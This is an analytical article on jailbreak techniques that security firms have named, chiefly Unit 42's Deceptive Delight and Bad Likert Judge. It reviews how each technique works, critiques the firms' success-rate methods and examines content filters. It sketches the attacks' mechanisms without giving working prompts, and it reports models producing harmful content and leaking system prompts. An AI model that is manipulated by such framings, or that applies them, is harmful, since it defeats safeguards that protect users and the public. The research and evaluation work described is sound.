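# Named Jailbreaks Published by Security Firms: Deceptive Delight, Bad Likert Judge and Similar Disclosures

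## Jailbreaks, and how security firms came to name them

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as working malware or instructions for making a weapon. Chatbot users have shared jailbreaks on X and other websites, and academic researchers have studied them. In 2024, security firms began to publish techniques too, each with a memorable name and often a success rate. A named disclosure is a public report in which a firm gives a jailbreak technique its own name. The best-known examples are Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge, both from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

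The success rates are easy to misread because Unit 42 switched off the content filters for its main tests. A commercial chatbot usually has both content filters and safety training.

### Safety training and content filters

Safety training changes the model itself: after training a model on a very large body of text, a developer trains it further to refuse certain requests. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) lists the common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. In another method, a model assesses answers against written principles. Developers also run automated searches for prompts that produce unsafe replies, to train the model against them.

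Safety training gives a model a tendency to refuse rather than a list of forbidden topics, and the model keeps the forbidden knowledge. The tendency can be weak when a request looks unlike anything in the safety training. Other things the model has learned, such as following instructions, can also override it. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), which introduced the Crescendo jailbreak, credits these two explanations to earlier work by Wei and colleagues. It also says that any jailbreak narrows the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do.

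A content filter is a separate program that sits between the user and the model. It runs a classifier over the incoming message, the outgoing reply or both, and blocks whatever the classifier marks as harmful. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* stresses that a chatbot's operator can tighten or replace a filter without changing the model. But a filter has to be fast, or users will notice the delay, so it is much less capable of interpreting text than the model it protects, according to Unit 42's *Deceptive Delight*. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists six places to put a defence, including steps that rewrite the user's prompt or revise the model's reply.

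Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the filtered arrangement as

Filter(LLM(Filter(P))).

The prompt goes through an input filter, whatever passes goes to the large language model (LLM), and the reply goes through an output filter. An attack on a product built this way has to beat both filters as well as the model, while an attack on the bare model has no filters to beat.

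The two tests can give quite different results for the same prompts. Unit 42 compared the filters on three unnamed cloud platforms, finishing the work before 10 March 2025. It used 123 jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, all of which human raters had already judged successful. All three platforms ran the same underlying model. With the input filters off, the model refused 109 of the prompts. Of the 14 that remained, the platforms' output filters stopped 9, 13 and 8, which left 5, 1 and 6 harmful replies. The success rate was therefore about 11% for the model alone and about 4%, 1% and 5% with the platforms' output filters on.

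It is also worth noticing that all 123 prompts had worked before and only 14 worked on this model. A jailbreak succeeds against a particular model at a particular time. (These prompts were public, too, so the model's developer could have trained against them.)

Either protection can fail while the other holds. In Unit 42's comparison, requests framed as role-play were the most common kind to get past the input filters, but the model then refused most of them. Russinovich and colleagues found the opposite in two of the ten tasks they tried by hand on Google's Gemini chatbot. The Gemini Pro model produced the forbidden text, and a filter then blocked it. They confirmed this by running the same attack through Google's API without the content filters.

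Setting every filter to maximum can block harmless prompts. When Unit 42 did this on three platforms, one blocked 131 of 1,000 harmless prompts, 95 of them mathematics questions. The other two blocked 1 and 6 at the input, but one of those two was also by far the worst at stopping jailbreaks there. An operator with paying customers may well choose a looser setting than a tester would. If so, tests at the strictest setting overstate the protection that users actually have.

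Xin and colleagues ran ten published attacks against a range of filters and found that nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter. They conclude that earlier studies, which had looked at models alone, may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. That seems right, but a product runs only one or two filters, so the choice of filter matters a great deal. When Xin and colleagues used CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as programming tasks, on one of Meta's Llama models, OpenAI's moderation filter missed 76% of the attempts, while Meta's PromptGuard missed none.

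### What a success rate counts

A jailbreak is an attack on a model by its user. Ho, in *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks*, distinguishes it from an indirect prompt attack, in which a third party hides instructions in, for example, an email that an assistant later reads. Because the attacker is the user, the harm is more limited. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* notes that such an attack does not in itself expose other users' data or give the attacker control of the system. The attacker gets text or images that the model would otherwise have withheld.

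Many named jailbreaks are multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker spreads the attempt over several messages. These are hard to detect with a filter that checks one message at a time. In April 2024, Microsoft explained that no single message in a Crescendo attack was a threat by itself, so its standard input filter had nothing to catch. Its engineers then ran their existing detectors on the whole conversation, which significantly reduced the attack's effectiveness without any improvement to the detectors.

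The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, or ASR. Unit 42's *Bad Likert Judge* gives the standard definition, which is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. A judge, either a person or a program, decides which attempts succeeded. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) describes human evaluation as the long-standing gold standard, but it is costly and hard to scale. For Deceptive Delight, Unit 42 ran 8,000 cases and, like many researchers, used another language model as the judge.

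A success rate also needs a baseline, which is how often the model answers the same harmful requests without the technique. Some models answer some harmful requests when asked directly, and those answers should not be counted as successes for the technique.

In an invented example, a tester sends a model 200 harmful requests without the technique, and the judge counts 20 harmful replies, a baseline of 10%. With the technique, the judge counts 140, a success rate of 70%. That is an increase of 60 percentage points, or a sevenfold rise. The rate can change even if the model's replies stay the same. A stricter judge that requires usable detail might count only 90 of the same replies as harmful, which lowers the rate to 45%. If the tester instead keeps the first judge and adds an output filter that stops nine in ten of the 140 harmful replies, 14 get through and the rate is 7%.

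### The firms

Palo Alto Networks is a network-security company, and language models are not an obvious subject for it. Unit 42 consists of threat researchers and security consultants. The researchers study attackers and their methods, partly to improve the protection in the company's own products, and the consultants help customers before, during and after a breach. (The name is a nod to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, as Unit 42 explains on its website.)

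Palo Alto Networks is interested in chatbots because its customers' employees use them at work, sometimes without permission, and the chatbots belong to outside companies. In another of its jailbreak studies, Unit 42 argues that an employer cannot count on any model to resist every jailbreak but can monitor when and how staff use models. Palo Alto Networks sells products for that purpose, and Unit 42 sells an AI Security Assessment. The company also has products for organisations that run their own AI systems and have to decide which filters to switch on.

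Two other firms covered here are HiddenLayer, which specialises in the security of AI systems, and Trend Micro, a general security company that has added a scanner for testing language models to its products.

Microsoft is both a security firm and a model developer. It supplies language models through its Azure cloud service and its Copilot assistants, and it sells security products such as Defender and Purview, which it recommends in its post on Skeleton Key. A jailbreak therefore exposes a flaw in its AI products and also gives customers a reason to buy its security products. Microsoft could change its own AI products after finding Crescendo and Skeleton Key, and it reports that it did. Unit 42, by contrast, has to leave the repair to the other company when it finds a weakness in that company's model.

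### Six names in two years

The sequence starts with Crescendo. Microsoft researchers published their paper on the technique on 2 April 2024, according to SC Media's *Microsoft’s ‘AI Watchdog’ defends against new LLM jailbreak method*. Crescendo relies on a model's tendency to follow the direction of a conversation, and especially to build on text it has just written. Security firms quickly began tracking it as a threat. Cisco's *AI Cyber Threat Intelligence Roundup* (2024) listed Crescendo under "Notable Threats and Developments" for that April.

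Skeleton Key followed on 26 June 2024. Microsoft had already mentioned it in a conference talk as Master Key. The jailbreak works because some models accept changes to their own rules of behaviour. Microsoft chose the name because affected models would then comply with requests of every kind.

Unit 42 published Deceptive Delight on 23 October 2024. The technique puts an unsafe topic among harmless ones, and Unit 42 attributes its success to the model's limited attention going to the harmless part. It succeeded about 65% of the time on average across eight models with their content filters off. Bad Likert Judge came out on 31 December 2024 and also targeted models without their filters. A Likert scale is a rating scale common in questionnaires, and the technique exploits the fact that a model able to grade harmful text must have some grasp of what such text contains. The "bad judge" is the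 model under attack, not the separate model that the testers use to judge whether the attack has worked.

HiddenLayer disclosed Policy Puppetry in April 2025, and Forbes' *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM’s Safeguards* (2025) covered it on the 24th. The weakness is that a model may treat text formatted like a policy file as authoritative. HiddenLayer made the broadest claim of the six, that the technique works on all the major models. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* names eight developers whose models the firm tested and adds that some cases needed minor adjustments.

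The last of the six is sockpuppeting, which Trend Micro described in a report published on 10 April 2026. It depends on a model's tendency to stay consistent with the opening of a reply, even when someone else wrote it. Strictly speaking, this is not a named disclosure, because Trend Micro did not invent the name. Kien Do, who wrote the report, credits the name to a 2026 paper by Dotsinski and Eustratiadis. Trend Micro tested the technique on commercial models and built it into its scanner.

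A jailbreak's name and reported success rate leave several questions open. Do the techniques work as the firms report, and do they work on products as people use them? Were the techniques new, or had researchers already described the weaknesses under other names or none? Did the model developers change anything as a result? What does a firm gain by naming a jailbreak?

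## Deceptive Delight: the test and its results

According to Unit 42, Deceptive Delight works because a model fails to detect a harmful topic mixed in with harmless ones. The attack takes two or three messages, fewer than Crescendo and similar multi-turn attacks.

### How Unit 42 tested it

Unit 42's researchers wrote 40 unsafe topics by hand, in six categories that they labelled hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual, violence and dangerous. For each topic they prepared five versions of the attack, which used different harmless topics or a different number of them. They ran every version five times on each of eight models, since a model's answer to the same prompt can vary from one run to the next. The total is

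40 topics × 5 versions × 5 runs × 8 models = 8,000 cases,

or 1,000 cases per model and 200 per topic. Unit 42 kept the models anonymous and switched off the content filters.

Using five versions was a sensible precaution because a jailbreak's success rate can change considerably with its settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) criticizes many research papers for reporting only a few of the possible settings.

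Unit 42 also averaged over the five runs, which is stricter than the way some researchers count. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, describe a common rule that counts a request as a success if any of several attempts works. If each attempt independently had a 64.6% chance of success, the average Unit 42 found, at least one of five attempts would succeed 99.4% of the time. The same rule would raise a baseline of 5.8% to about 26%.

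A language model gave each reply a harmfulness score, for how unsafe the content was, and a quality score, for how relevant and detailed it was on the unsafe topic. An attempt succeeded only if both scores were 3 or higher. (Unit 42 gives the scales as 1 to 5 in one place and 0 to 5 in another.) The quality score is especially important for this technique because a mostly harmless reply may contain a single alarming sentence. Such a reply fails unless it also has some detail on the unsafe topic. Unit 42's definition of quality doesn't include accuracy, so a detailed reply full of mistakes could still pass.

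Unit 42 cites two studies to support using a language model as a judge, but neither tested Unit 42's own scoring. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) found that the best of six judges, Meta's Llama-3-70B, agreed with human experts on 90.7% of 300 examples. That judge gave yes-or-no verdicts, whereas Unit 42 wrote its own instructions and asked for two graded scores.

The other study is *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024). Unit 42 says that the model it chose had the highest correlation with human judges in that study, which covered 20 datasets on subjects including grammar and translation. The models' agreement with people was among the lowest on toxicity and safety, and on some of the safety ratings the models agreed with people less often than they would have by chance. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a judge against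 human ratings for the particular task before using it, but Unit 42 doesn't report doing so.

### What the test found

When Unit 42 put the unsafe topics to the models directly, the average success rate was 5.8%. With Deceptive Delight it was 64.6% (which Unit 42 rounds to 65%), about eleven times as high.

If the same judge scored the baseline, it marked 5.8% of the replies to plain requests as harmful, so it cannot have mistaken refusals for harmful answers much more often than that. But it may well have made more mistakes on long replies that mix harmful and harmless material, which are harder to grade than flat refusals.

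The 5.8% baseline is low partly because Unit 42 began by checking that its topics were harmful enough for most models to refuse. It therefore does not measure how often models answer harmful requests in general.

SC Media's *New LLM jailbreak method with 65% success rate developed by researchers* gives success rates ranging from 48% for the most resistant of the eight models to 80.6% for the least resistant. The attack also tended to succeed more often against models that answered more of the plain requests. SC Media reported the baseline and the absence of content filters, but SecurityWeek's *‘Deceptive Delight’ Jailbreak Tricks Gen-AI by Embedding Unsafe Topics in Benign Narratives* reported the 65% success rate without either.

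Success rates also varied by category, with sexual content and hate much lower than the rest. It is less clear which category had the highest rate. In Unit 42's text it is violence on most models, but in the description of its chart it is self-harm and dangerous. Unit 42 suggests that most models have stronger protections against sexual content and hate speech. It also warns that its choice of topics, or the way the judge rated severity in each category, may have biased the comparison. The warning deserves some weight because 40 topics across six categories average only six or seven each. The pattern held across models, but they were all tested on the same topics, so a few unusually easy or difficult ones would have shifted every model's results in the same direction.

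Unit 42 then compared the success rates after two, three and four messages. The rate was usually highest after the third. Between the second and third messages, the average harmfulness score rose by 21% and the average quality score by 33%, but the success rate does not necessarily rise by the same amount. For example, a hypothetical quality score that rises by a third from 2.4 to 3.2 crosses the threshold, while one that rises from 3 to 4 had already passed it.

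A fourth message lowered the success rate. The two scores stayed about level overall and fell slightly on some models. Unit 42 believes the conversation contains so much harmful text by then that the model's safety training is more likely to take effect. This is plausible because the content filters were off, so any refusal had to come from the model itself, but Unit 42 did not test the explanation separately.

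The success rate also depends on the choice of 3 as the threshold. Unit 42 recalculated the rate at each threshold from 1 to 5 and found it highest at 1 and 2 and markedly lower at 5, which requires the top mark on both scores. Unit 42 justifies 3 as the mid-point of the scale and acknowledges that any such rate is subjective and sensitive to the definition of success.

### How precise is 64.6%?

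Unit 42 gives no margin of error, which is normal in this field. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) looked at three years of papers that report attack success rates and found statistical tests of those rates in only about 5% of them.

The number of cases makes the result look very precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a success rate, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate that an unlimited supply of similar cases would give:

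standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a success rate of 64.6% across 8,000 independent cases, the standard error is 0.53 percentage points.

However, Unit 42's cases are not independent, because each topic has 200 of them. If models readily write about one unsafe topic and nearly always refuse another, 200 cases on one topic provide much less information than 200 cases on different topics. In the extreme case, where all the cases on a topic succeed or fail together, the test has only 40 independent observations, and the standard error is √(0.646 × 0.354 / 40) ≈ 0.076, or 7.6 percentage points.

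Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which corrects for how similar the results within each group are. He describes it as a sliding scale between the two extremes. The middle row below uses an invented correlation of 0.2 between any two cases on the same topic. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

| Relation between cases on one topic | Standard error | 95% interval |
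|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 points | 64% to 66% |
| Correlation of 0.2 (invented) | 3.4 points | 58% to 71% |
| All succeed or fail together | 7.6 points | 50% to 79% |

The results rule out both the first row and the last, so the truth lies somewhere between them. Sexual and hate topics had lower success rates on model after model, which would be very unlikely if the topic made no difference. But if every topic either always succeeded or always failed, all eight models would have had the same success rate, and their rates ranged from 48% to 80.6%. Unit 42 could narrow the remaining possibilities by publishing the success rate for each topic on each model.

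More runs of the same cases would not have helped much, because repetition averages out the randomness in a model's answers but does not make up for the small number of topics. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer varies evenly across the questions from 0 to 100%. Running each question five times instead of once would reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by 53%, and no number of runs could reduce it by more than 67%. Unit 42 needed more topics to get a more precise rate.

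None of this undermines the main comparison. Even if all the cases on a topic succeeded or failed together, both in the baseline and under attack, the difference of 58.8 points would be about seven times its standard error. However, the formula assumes that the topics are a random sample from a larger set, which hand-written topics are not. It also covers only these eight models, and another eight could have a quite different average.

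### Does limited attention explain it?

Unit 42 attributes the result to the model's limited "attention span", its capacity to keep track of context. It compares the model to a person who skims a detailed report and misses an important warning. On the simplest reading, adding more harmless material should make the attack succeed more often.

In Unit 42's own comparison, the success rate did not rise steadily with the number of harmless topics. It was 63.7% with one, 68.6% with two and 60.5% with three, so three topics worked less well than one. A single harmless topic raised the rate from a baseline of 5.8% to within a point of the overall average, so the amount of distraction seems to matter much less than whether there is any.

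Unit 42 says that the quality score starts to fall when there are more than two harmless topics, and that this lowers the success rate. This is reasonable, since a model with more topics to cover may write less about each, so its answers could become too thin to count as successes even as it grows more distracted. But if the theory allows the success rate to either rise or fall, these three figures cannot support it. The harmfulness score would be a better test, because a more distracted model should produce content at least as harmful as before, but Unit 42 does not report that score by number of harmless topics.

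Unit 42 also calls the differences between the three rates "not significant", but reports no statistical test. If the cases were independent and evenly divided among the three groups, the drop from 68.6% to 60.5% would be about six standard errors, far more than chance would produce. Unit 42 may mean only that the differences are small.

The third message is harder to explain with this theory. It concerns only the unsafe topic, so little harmless text remains to distract the model, yet the attack usually does best at this stage. The model's tendency to continue what it has already written, which Crescendo exploits, would explain this result better. The fall at the fourth message is easier to reconcile with limited attention, since harmful text is harder to overlook when it makes up more of the conversation.

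Research on other jailbreaks offers better evidence for the general idea. A language model's attention weights determine how much each part of the text influences the next word. *Attention Slipping* (2025) measured these weights during several attacks, including one in which a program gradually alters the prompt until the model complies. As the attacks progressed, the weight on the harmful part of the request shrank. The study also found that two existing defences worked better the more of that weight they restored. Something similar may happen in Deceptive Delight, but Unit 42 did not measure attention weights, so its experiment cannot show whether this happens.

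Another possible cause is the unfamiliar form of the request, which safety training may not have covered. If so, the number of harmless topics should make little difference, which is close to what Unit 42 found. Testing the unfamiliar form without the harmless topics could separate the two explanations.

### What the design can support

The experiment's best feature is that Unit 42 tried the same topics on the same models with and without the technique, so neither easy topics nor weak models can account for the rise. The technique did use more messages than the plain request, and extra attempts can raise the success rate by themselves. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2, an older Meta model, 50 plain harmful requests 100 times each, a judge that rated how specific and convincing the answers were counted a success on half of the requests. But with only three independent attempts at 5.8%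 each, the success rate would be about 16%, so most of the increase would still come from the technique.

Because the filters were off, though, the experiment cannot show how often the attack would succeed against a chatbot as people use it. Unit 42 expects the harmless material to mislead content filters too, but still recommends switching them on as a defence. A filter that misses some attempts could still stop others, but Unit 42 did not test how many, or whether the careful system instructions it also recommends would help.

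Unit 42 says it could not test every model and cautions that the technique targets edge cases and does not necessarily reflect typical use. It also says that most models are safe when people operate them responsibly, and that the results are not evidence that AI is inherently insecure.

Because the models are anonymous, nobody outside Unit 42 can repeat the test exactly. Keysight, which sells network-testing equipment, says in *Camouflage & Distraction* (2025) that its researchers replicated the attack, and it added the technique to one of its products. Keysight gives no success rate, so its account confirms that the attack can work but not the 65% success rate.

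A much larger group has since used the same paired design on other jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested 264 harmful prompts with and without eleven known attacks on eight models that anyone can download. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of 7.57 points, though three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. The study was not a replication of Deceptive Delight, since its attacks used one message each, its models were different, and its average includes weak attacks along with strong ones. Even so, Unit 42's increase of 58.8 points looks unusually large by comparison, and it is not a safe guide to what a published jailbreak typically adds.

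## Bad Likert Judge: the test and its results

Unit 42 published Bad Likert Judge about ten weeks after Deceptive Delight. It again tested models with their content filters off, but this time also repeated the attack with the filters on.

The psychologist Rensis Likert introduced his scale in 1932 to measure attitudes. Yang, Sung and Chou (2026), in *How continuous is continuous enough?*, describe the original version as five evenly spaced answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with a neutral answer in the middle. Unit 42's technique uses a looser scale that grades how harmful a text is, so it has no statement to agree with and no neutral midpoint. SC Media's *New LLM jailbreak uses models’ evaluation skills against them* more accurately calls it "Likert-like".

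Bad Likert Judge gives the model a grading task of this kind to get it to write the harmful text itself. Unit 42 believes this indirect request may not trigger the model's safety training.

### The test

Unit 42 chose eight categories: seven kinds of harmful content (hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, indiscriminate weapons, illegal activities and malware) and system-prompt leakage. A system prompt contains the instructions an operator gives a model before any user writes to it, and the operator may want to keep them confidential.

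The researchers listed topics for each category, which gave them 1,440 cases. They ran these with and without the technique, as in the Deceptive Delight test, but Unit 42 does not mention first checking that most models would refuse the topics.

Like Deceptive Delight, Bad Likert Judge used more messages than the plain request, which could account for a small part of the rise in success rate. It took at least two messages, and the researchers could add one or two more if the reply was not harmful enough. Unit 42 does not report how many cases needed the extra messages, or what the success rate was without them.

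The test covered six models, and Unit 42's post does not name them or the companies behind them. The Hacker News' *AI Jailbreak* (2025) lists the companies as Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, but neither account matches a company to a result.

It is also unclear whether 1,440 is the number of cases for each model or for all six together. If it is the total, each model had 240 cases, an average of 30 per category. Harassment seems to have had fewer, perhaps 20 per model, because the non-zero rates Unit 42 gives for it (20%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 90% and 95%) are all multiples of 5. With 20 cases, a single reply changes the rate by 5 points, so small differences between categories mean little.

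### The judge

As before, a separate language model judged the replies, scoring each from 1 to 3. A refusal or a harmless answer scored 1, an answer on the harmful topic without enough detail to be harmful scored 2, and very specific information or detailed steps scored 3. Unit 42 does not state which scores counted as a success, but its wording implies that only a 3 did.

The line between scores of 2 and 3 matters a good deal for this technique. Within a week of the disclosure, Techopedia's *‘Bad Likert Judge’ AI Jailbreak Tricks Popular Chatbots* reported that the technique was "100% effective" on three public chatbots, but described the answers as moderate and general. Many of those answers would probably have scored 2 on Unit 42's scale and failed.

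Unit 42 tested this judge before relying on it, a step it did not report for Deceptive Delight. It built a set of replies covering all the categories, scored them by hand and compared the judge's scores with its own. The judge's accuracy was 0.85. Its precision was also 0.85, meaning that people agreed with 85% of its verdicts of success, and its recall was 0.83, meaning that it found 83% of the replies that people had marked as successes. Unit 42 concludes that a verdict of success deserves relatively high confidence. That is fair for a single verdict, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* points out that mistaken successes also inflate the overall rate. Unit 42 doesn't say how many replies it tested, so the margin of error for these figures is unknown.

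### System-prompt leakage

In seven of the eight categories, the technique raised the success rate on most models. The exception was system-prompt leakage, where the rate rose from 0% to 100% on Model 1 but stayed at 0% on the other five. Those five did respond, but Unit 42 found their answers too generic to be harmful. Most contained only a statement that the model would not produce harmful content, or that its developer had trained it on a broad dataset.

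Both results are hard to interpret because Unit 42 does not say whether it gave the models a system prompt for the test, and a model without one has nothing to leak. It also does not say whether it compared Model 1's replies with a real system prompt. A judge without access to the original cannot distinguish a leaked prompt from a plausible one that the model invented.

The leakage category also explains an apparent contradiction in the published figures. Unit 42 gives Model 6 an average success rate of 77% in one place and 87.6% in another. The lower figure averages all eight categories, including a zero for leakage. Without the zero, the average is 88%, which matches the higher figure apart from rounding.

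### Results by model

The same correction works for every model. Unit 42 gives each model's average over eight categories, so the average over the seven harmful-content categories is

(8 × published average − leakage rate) / 7.

For Model 1 this is (8 × 81 − 100) / 7 = 78.3%. For Model 2, which leaked nothing, it is (8 × 72 − 0) / 7 = 82.3%.

The average baselines for Models 1 to 5 also have to be calculated. Unit 42 reports only the few categories in which these models answered plain requests, and the rates for the rest were zero. Model 3, for example, answered 20% of the harassment requests and 6% of those on illegal activities, so its average baseline is (20 + 6) / 7 = 3.7%. For Model 6, Unit 42 reports the average directly, 59.4%.

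The table is reconstructed from these published figures, with every category weighted equally. Only the second column and Model 6's baseline come directly from Unit 42. The bottom row averages the six models.

| Model | Published average, eight categories | With the technique, seven categories | Baseline, seven categories | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 78.3% | 0% | 78.3 |
| 2 | 72% | 82.3% | 0.9% | 81.4 |
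| 3 | 73% | 83.4% | 3.7% | 79.7 |
| 4 | 74% | 84.6% | 2.9% | 81.7 |
| 5 | 32% | 36.6% | 5.7% | 30.9 |
| 6 | 77% | 88.0% | 59.4% | 28.6 |
| Average | 68.2% | 75.5% | 12.1% | 63.4 |

Unit 42's chart gives 77.7% for Model 1 and 87.6% for Model 6, and SC Media gives 36.9% for Model 5. The reconstructed figures are within about 0.6 points of all three, which is roughly the error that rounding would cause. The reconstruction also matches Unit 42's finding that Model 4 had the largest rise, of more than 80 points, and Model 6 the smallest.

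The rise was about 80 points for four of the six models and about 30 for the other two, so the average of 63 points is not close to the result for any model. The average also depends heavily on which models Unit 42 chose. If it had tested another model like Model 5 instead of Model 2, the average rise would have been 55 points.

The success rates for Models 5 and 6 rose by similar amounts for opposite reasons. Model 6 already answered 59.4% of the plain requests, so its rate could rise by at most 40.6 points, and the technique achieved about 70% of that. Model 5's rate could have risen by 94 points but rose by 31, about a third of that. Model 5 was the most resistant of the six models, while Model 6 was the least resistant with or without the technique. Unit 42 likewise attributes Model 6's small rise to weak safety training.

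Model 5's resistance was also uneven. The technique succeeded 93% of the time on hate and more than 75% of the time on harassment. The model's overall average implies an average of at most about 18% across the other five harmful-content categories, and the rate for illegal activities was only 11%. Model 5 resisted requests about weapons and malware better than the other models did, but it produced hate content about as often. Unit 42 does not explain the difference, and nobody else can investigate it without knowing which model it was.

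The baseline average of 12% is just as uneven, because most of it comes from Model 6. The other five models averaged 2.6%.

The results by category complicate Unit 42's suggestion, after Deceptive Delight, that most models have stronger protections against hate speech and sexual content. The baselines for Bad Likert Judge fit this idea, since Models 1 to 5 refused every plain request in both categories. Under attack, however, hate had the highest rate on Model 5 and shared the highest on Model 3, at 90%. Sexual content shared the highest rate on Model 4, also at 90%. Protection that works against plain requests, or even against one jailbreak, may not work against another. (The topics were probably different in the two tests, which could also have changed the ranking.)

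### How large was the rise?

Unit 42 gives two figures for how much the technique raises the average success rate over the baseline: "more than 60%" in its summary and "over 75 percentage points" in its results. Both figures describe the same comparison, so both can be right only if "more than 60%" is a very cautious way to put it.

The reconstruction supports the summary:

75.5% − 12.1% = 63.4 percentage points.

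The 60% in the summary must mean percentage points, because going from 12.1% to 75.5% is a relative increase of more than 500%. The summary's figure also fits only if the average excludes system-prompt leakage. With leakage included, the rise is about 58 points.

An average rise of more than 75 points is impossible on Unit 42's own figures. The success rates for Models 5 and 6 rose by only about 30 points each, so the rates for the other four would have had to rise by nearly 98 points on average, but none of those four had a success rate above 90% in any of the seven harmful-content categories.

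The most likely explanation is that someone described the success rate as the increase. The average success rate with the technique was 75.5%, so "over 75" is correct for the rate. This is a guess, but no other average of these figures comes as close to 75.

The reconstruction is approximate, but the uncertainty is too small to bring the rise close to 75 points. The published averages are whole numbers, so rounding could shift each model's result by about 0.6 points. Weighting by the number of cases, which Unit 42 does not break down by category, could shift the results further. SC Media gives an average success rate of 71.6% without showing its calculation, and that figure would put the rise at about 60 points.

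A rise of 63 points is still very large, and slightly larger than the 58.8 points for Deceptive Delight, but this doesn't establish that Bad Likert Judge is the stronger technique. Unit 42 used different categories and a different scoring scale for each test, and because the models are anonymous, readers cannot tell whether any model appeared in both.

### What the grading contributes

Unit 42 argues that the technique works because a model that can evaluate harmful text has learned the concepts behind it. The premise is reasonable, but it explains only why the model can write the text, not why it stops refusing, which is harder to explain. Any model that has read a great deal about malware can write such text, whether or not anyone asks it to grade something.

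The experiment doesn't show how much the grading task contributes, because it compared the full technique only with a plain request. Testing the same indirect request without the grading task would measure that contribution. If the two versions worked equally well, the cause would more likely be the unfamiliar form of the request, as it may be for Deceptive Delight.

If grading ability is the weakness, models that grade harmful text more accurately should be easier to jailbreak this way, at least among models with similar baselines. Unit 42 could have tested this by measuring each model's grading against its hand-scored replies, but it reports using them only on its own judge. Model 5, which resisted the attack, would have been the most interesting case, because poor grading would support this explanation and accurate grading would count against it.

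### With the filters on

Unit 42 tested content filters against Bad Likert Judge, whereas it had recommended them for Deceptive Delight without testing them. It turned on every filter the AI services offered, for both prompts and replies, at the strongest setting.

Unit 42 reports that the filters reduced the success rate by an average of 89.2 percentage points. This cannot be right as worded, since a success rate cannot fall by more than its starting value. Before filtering, the average for all six models was about 75%, and the highest average for any model was 87.6%.

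The figure makes sense as a relative cut, meaning that the filters stopped 89.2% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. SC Media reports it that way. The remaining success rate would then be

75.5% × (1 − 0.892) ≈ 8%,

a fall of about 67 points. If Unit 42 instead worked out the cut for each model and averaged the six results, the remaining rate depends on which models' filters missed the most. It could be anywhere from about 4% to 9.5%.

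For anyone who uses a filtered product, this result matters more than the headline 75% success rate. That rate is relevant to organisations that run a model on their own servers without a filter, and to cloud customers who have switched the filters off. For everyone else, it measures how well the attack would work without their filters.

The filtered result is also more useful to an operator. Without filters, even Model 5, the most resistant model, failed about 37% of the time, more than four times the estimated average with filters. So in this test, switching on the filters reduced failures more than choosing Model 5 would have.

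But 8% probably understates the success rate for products with looser settings, and the test did not measure how many harmless prompts the strongest setting would block. The rate could also vary widely with the choice of filter. In Unit 42's later comparison of three cloud platforms, the output filters stopped 64%, 93% and 57% of the harmful replies. If they did equally well against Bad Likert Judge, they would leave success rates of about 27%, 5% and 32%. These rates are only illustrative, since the filter percentages come from 14 replies to other jailbreaks.

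Unit 42 does not report how often plain requests succeed with the filters on. The filters would presumably block many of those too, so it is unclear how much risk the technique adds in a filtered product. If the filters cut the baseline success rate of plain requests by the same 89.2%, it would fall from 12.1% to about 1.3%, and the technique would add about 7 percentage points instead of 63.

Unit 42 also does not describe any attempt to adapt the attack to the filters, though it acknowledges that determined attackers could still get around them. An attacker who sees a message blocked can reword it and try again, so the success rate for a persistent attacker would probably be higher than 8%.

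## Tests on named models and public products

Unit 42's two main tests give success rates for unnamed models. After the Bad Likert Judge test, Unit 42 said it withheld the names to avoid creating false impressions about particular companies. Developers and customers can more easily check reports that name the models, but most of those reports give no success rates.

### Skeleton Key

Microsoft tested Skeleton Key in April and May 2024 and found that it worked on seven models from six companies: Meta's Llama 3 70B, Google's Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Cohere's Command R Plus. The researchers gave each model tasks in areas such as explosives, biological weapons, drugs and racism. According to Microsoft, the affected models "complied fully and without censorship", apart from adding a warning before the answer.

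Microsoft does not report how many tasks it tried, how many attempts each one took or how often the models answered the same requests without the technique. The missing baseline matters more for some areas on Microsoft's list, such as political content, because models already answer many plain questions about politics. Microsoft also labels five of the models "hosted" and two "base" without saying whether any had content filters switched on.

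GPT-4 was the exception. It resisted the attack in an ordinary user message but complied when the same text was in the system message. Most products do not let their users write the system message, but a developer with direct access to the model can. Microsoft concludes that GPT-4's separation of the two kinds of message made the attack harder. GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, was among the seven that complied.

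In a pass-or-fail demonstration like this, one harmful answer is enough to show that a model's safety training can fail. Because the seven models came from six companies, the demonstration also shows that the weakness was not limited to one company's training. It is much weaker evidence of how often the attack works.

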